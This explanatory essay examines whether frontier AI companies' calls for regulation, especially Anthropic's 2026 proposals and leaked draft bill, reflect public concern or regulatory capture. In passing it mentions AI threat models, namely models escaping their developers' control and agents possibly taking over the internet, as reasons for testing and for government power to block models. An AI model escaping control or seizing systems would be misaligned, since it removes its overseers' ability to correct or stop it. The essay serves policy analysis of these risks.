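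Party politics helped SB 53. In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress were considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Newsom's office released the experts' report under the headline *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (California Governor's Office, 2025), making a cautious academic study part of a quarrel with the president. Two weeks later, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Newsom, who had vetoed the stricter bill, now had a political reason to sign a milder one and show that California could regulate AI without the federal government.

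Officials have acted faster after incidents than after any statement. Within about four months of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI faced subpoenas, a Senate inquiry and a lawsuit by California. The warnings still mattered, since Hawley used them in his inquiry. But investigators could use existing laws and powers, whereas a new federal law needed the agreement of both houses of Congress and the president. Neither the attack nor Hinton's briefing had led to one by mid-November.

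## Whether calls for regulation serve the companies that make them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day, around the end of November 2026, when Congress had not yet passed an AI safety law. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) concluded that the builders "don't trust themselves, or each other". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted their column and added that perhaps the companies just want rules that "cement their market position and block new competitors".

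### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Economists have studied this suspicion for decades as "regulatory capture", in which regulation comes to serve the regulated companies rather than the public. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that capture is the norm. He expected any industry with enough political power to use the state to keep new firms out. American regulators, for instance, had not allowed a single new major airline since 1938. Each existing airline gained a great deal from this, but passengers lost too little on each ticket to have a strong reason to organise against it.

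The economist Bruce Yandle added a second group of supporters in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983). Baptists in parts of the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because they closed legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, while the bootleggers helped them more quietly. Yandle's story explains why such rules pass and last, but it doesn't show that they are bad, since a Sunday ban could reduce drinking even if bootleggers profit from it.

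In Yandle's story, the moralists and the profiteers are different people. Dario Amodei could be both, since he fears a catastrophe and runs a company that might gain from rules its rivals find harder to meet.

The airlines Stigler described wanted strict rules, but companies can also capture policy by keeping rules weak. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for "How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?" (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academics. The study collected the experts' opinions and did not measure the companies' influence.

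Critics have accused Anthropic of both kinds of regulatory capture. The Trump adviser David Sacks thinks the company wants strict rules to protect its position, while safety advocates think its lobbyists have tried to weaken the rules.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it, rather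 than a pause.

Amodei signed the open letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a count from the first evening, when 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz noted that senior people were much more likely to sign than the average employee.

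The signatories turned to government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do. A company that sincerely wanted to be careful would therefore ask for a rule that binds every company.

A cartel would ask for the same thing. Companies in an ordinary cartel agree to produce less so that they can charge more. If the leading AI companies agreed to improve their models more slowly, they would save billions on training and feel less pressure to cut prices. The request alone isn't enough to determine their motive. But the July letter proposed no licence, threshold or ban that would keep a newcomer out, so it is little evidence of regulatory capture.

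### What Amodei proposed in September and November

Amodei turned the letter's general request into a plan. In September, he proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would admit outside evaluators and give them the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
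2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify that both sides were complying.

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of the second step are "legally challenging" and need government support. The obvious obstacle is competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

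On 30 November he proposed five principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or use inside the company.
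3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require them at every frontier company.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before it used a much more capable model to help build the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.
5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

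Amodei also wants to stop China from buying advanced chips or using them remotely, and to crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of this voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on future models, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. He could reply that a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, which is why he wants a law.

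Whether the speed limit would protect Anthropic's position depends on how legislators write it. Suppose company A finishes a powerful model on 1 January and company B matches it on 1 April. If the 90-day wait applies only to a model that sets a new record, A can start using its model for research on 1 April, the same day as B, and loses its three-month lead. If the wait applies to every model above a fixed level, B must wait until 30 June and A keeps its lead.

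### What Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's September call, but they committed themselves to different things.

Altman went furthest by promising to let embedded evaluators into OpenAI. He had already said in July, on a podcast quoted by Axios, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself. By early December, OpenAI's leaders were arguing that laboratories should prove their safety measures work before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

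Hassabis's position is less clear. When the Google researcher Stephanie Chan signed the July letter, she named him among the leaders who had publicly supported the *ability* to slow down. A person can support that ability without wanting to slow down now. Musk welcomed Amodei's essay, but Mowshowitz had described Musk's company SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, as "conspicuously missing" from the companies whose staff signed in July.

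In his September essay, Amodei asked for coordination in general terms. When he published the five principles eleven weeks later, in November, he asked for a government that could stop a company's training run. Backing the essay therefore did not mean endorsing the principles. As with the one-sentence statement of 2023, famous supporters are easier to find for a general aim than for a particular limit.

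### Sacks, Trump and the charge of capture

In September, David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House, called the alarm about AI a political ploy and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The claim about Coxon is hard to believe without evidence, since he gave up unvested shares and accused Anthropic itself of gambling with people's lives. AIAIAI.FYI reported that Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture.

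His charge is most plausible for the measures aimed at China. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation would hinder Anthropic's cheapest competitors while doing Anthropic little harm. They may still be good policy, because a model copied by distillation might lack the original's safeguards. The charge is weaker for the testing rules and the power to block models, which would burden Anthropic as much as anyone.

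President Trump had rejected the warnings in September, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's calls as "slamming into political intransigence". In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and the White House had also come to see AI leaders as a political liability. Terry (2026) wrote in the conservative magazine National Review that Amodei's November proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

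The Trump administration controls AI without a law written for that purpose. Nolan reports that in the two months before the July letter, the administration restricted some frontier models and allowed others, "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic had to suspend two models entirely for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A statute could limit officials as well as companies, which would benefit both Anthropic and anyone who wants such decisions to follow published rules.

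### Karpf: the leader should not set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, thinks Amodei is sincere but should not have this much influence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also argues that the September proposals all benefited Anthropic, and that Amodei wanted the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already did.

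Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors are backed by the threat of heavy government fines. Karpf thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its fraud came to light in 2001. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who sits at the next desk and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If the company's own investors pay the evaluators enough to prevent this, the evaluators are no longer independent.

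A legal requirement alone would not solve the problem of companies paying their own evaluators. Having a public body pay the evaluators from a levy on all frontier companies would at least stop each company from choosing and paying its own.

Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants people to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called for governments to require embedded evaluators, and in November Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. The stronger objection is that Amodei is helping to write the rules for his own company. Karpf would prefer that existing regulators act. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has argued that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

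He also predicted that Amodei's proposals would be "subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way". A leak tested this within a month.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft can be compared with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state AI laws, and according to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan agreed after Anthropic's model Mythos showed how capable AI was at hacking. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the June version of their bill required independent safety audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and overrode state laws on model development for three years.

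Anthropic's draft also required outside evaluators, but those evaluators could certify themselves. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove all this to a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

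The thresholds match those in California's law, where they help define which risks a company must plan for and report, but in Anthropic's draft they determined when the government could act at all. The word "imminent" is an even bigger problem. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents might be able to take over the internet. A court could reasonably decide that a danger six months away is not imminent, and by the time the danger was imminent, the model might already have escaped.

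Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collected safety advocates' objections:

- Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators without a licence to compete by offering the easiest audits at the lowest price.
- Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the court had to consider the harm that blocking a model would do, but was not told to consider the harm of leaving it available.
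- Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53. Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they already were.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules.

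Hashim also found some parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including the provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. A draft designed only to weaken regulation would probably not have included them.

The draft is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said in June. Amodei called for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The same day, the company asked Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The draft seems to fall short of that standard because it lets inspectors certify themselves.

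Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. Six weeks later, Amodei's principles reversed the two features that critics had disliked most:

| | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations they license |
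| Who can block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| What it can block | Release or use | Release, and also training and use inside the company |
| When | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion of damage | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |

The change shows that public criticism can change Anthropic's position, but not what the company would have supported if the draft had stayed secret. Writing a bill is also harder than writing an essay, and the proposal's effect depends heavily on what "a well-defined administrative process" means in practice.

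A sympathetic explanation for the October draft is that Anthropic had good reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department, because the government had blacklisted the company and suspended its models. Hashim accepts that this influenced the draft but does not think it excuses the result. He quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would fail to enforce them against everyone.

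The episode also complicates the comparison with Baptists and bootleggers. Yandle's Baptists did not object to others gaining from the Sunday ban, whereas the safety advocates, who share many of Anthropic's stated fears, read the details of the draft and publicly refused to support it.

### Four tests of motive

Nobody can observe a company's motives directly, but a company that wants regulation to benefit the public should behave differently from one that wants it to benefit itself.

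A sincere proposal should burden the company that makes it. The power to block training would be a heavy burden on Anthropic if an agency used it, and postponing a model for two months probably costs the company a significant amount of money. Embedded evaluators are a much smaller burden because Anthropic had already admitted them, and the measures against China are almost no burden at all. The November proposals therefore partly pass this test. The leaked draft does badly because it left Anthropic's own models very hard to stop.

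Stigler expected established firms to seek barriers against newcomers, and a fixed compliance cost can be such a barrier. A cost of $10 million a year would be 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20 per cent for a start-up that takes in $50 million. Amodei supports exempting models below the frontier, so most start-ups would not have to comply. This is good evidence against the crudest version of Sacks's charge. But a small company that reached the frontier would face the full cost, and so would developers of the strongest open-weight models. If the law defined the frontier by a fixed level of capability, it would also cover more small companies each year as powerful models became cheaper to build.

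**Does the company support strict bills it did not write?** Anthropic does worse on this test than on the others. It gave SB 1047 only hesitant support after winning amendments, and it backed the much milder SB 53. While Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic circulated its own draft, which was weaker in the most important respects.

A third federal bill is harder to judge. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill that sources described as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. A headline carried by the market news service Newsquawk (2026) later attributed a delay to disagreements with Anthropic. This is strong evidence of self-interest if Anthropic thought the bill too strict, and evidence of the opposite if it thought the bill too weak, but the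 headline does not specify which.

Anthropic can fairly say that its position has changed. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that the company and many safety advocates had concentrated on modest measures such as transparency because little else seemed possible, and that these were no longer enough. This explains Anthropic's caution in 2024 and 2025 better than its October 2026 draft, which came when Congress was already considering something stronger.

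In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Leading the Future, a rival group that wants lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Brockman's support for the group makes it harder to believe that OpenAI's calls for regulation are sincere.

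Anthropic's donation shows that it wants more regulation than much of the industry does, which counts against the claim that its support for regulation is a pretence. But a company seeking rules that suit it would also fund candidates who favour regulation. The text a company gives legislators in private is better evidence of what it wants, and the October draft is a rare example. Anthropic may look worse than its competitors partly because journalists obtained its draft and not theirs.

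The evidence suggests that Anthropic supports regulation out of both principle and self-interest. It has asked for rules that would restrict it and spent money to elect people who might pass them, but when its lobbyists wrote the details, they protected the company. It is therefore a poor choice to draft the law, though its proposals are useful.

Congress may soon produce more evidence. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI legislation they pass. If he is right, a company could endorse the strictest bill in Congress at almost no risk. Its support for a strict state bill that the governor was ready to sign would be more convincing evidence that it wants regulation.
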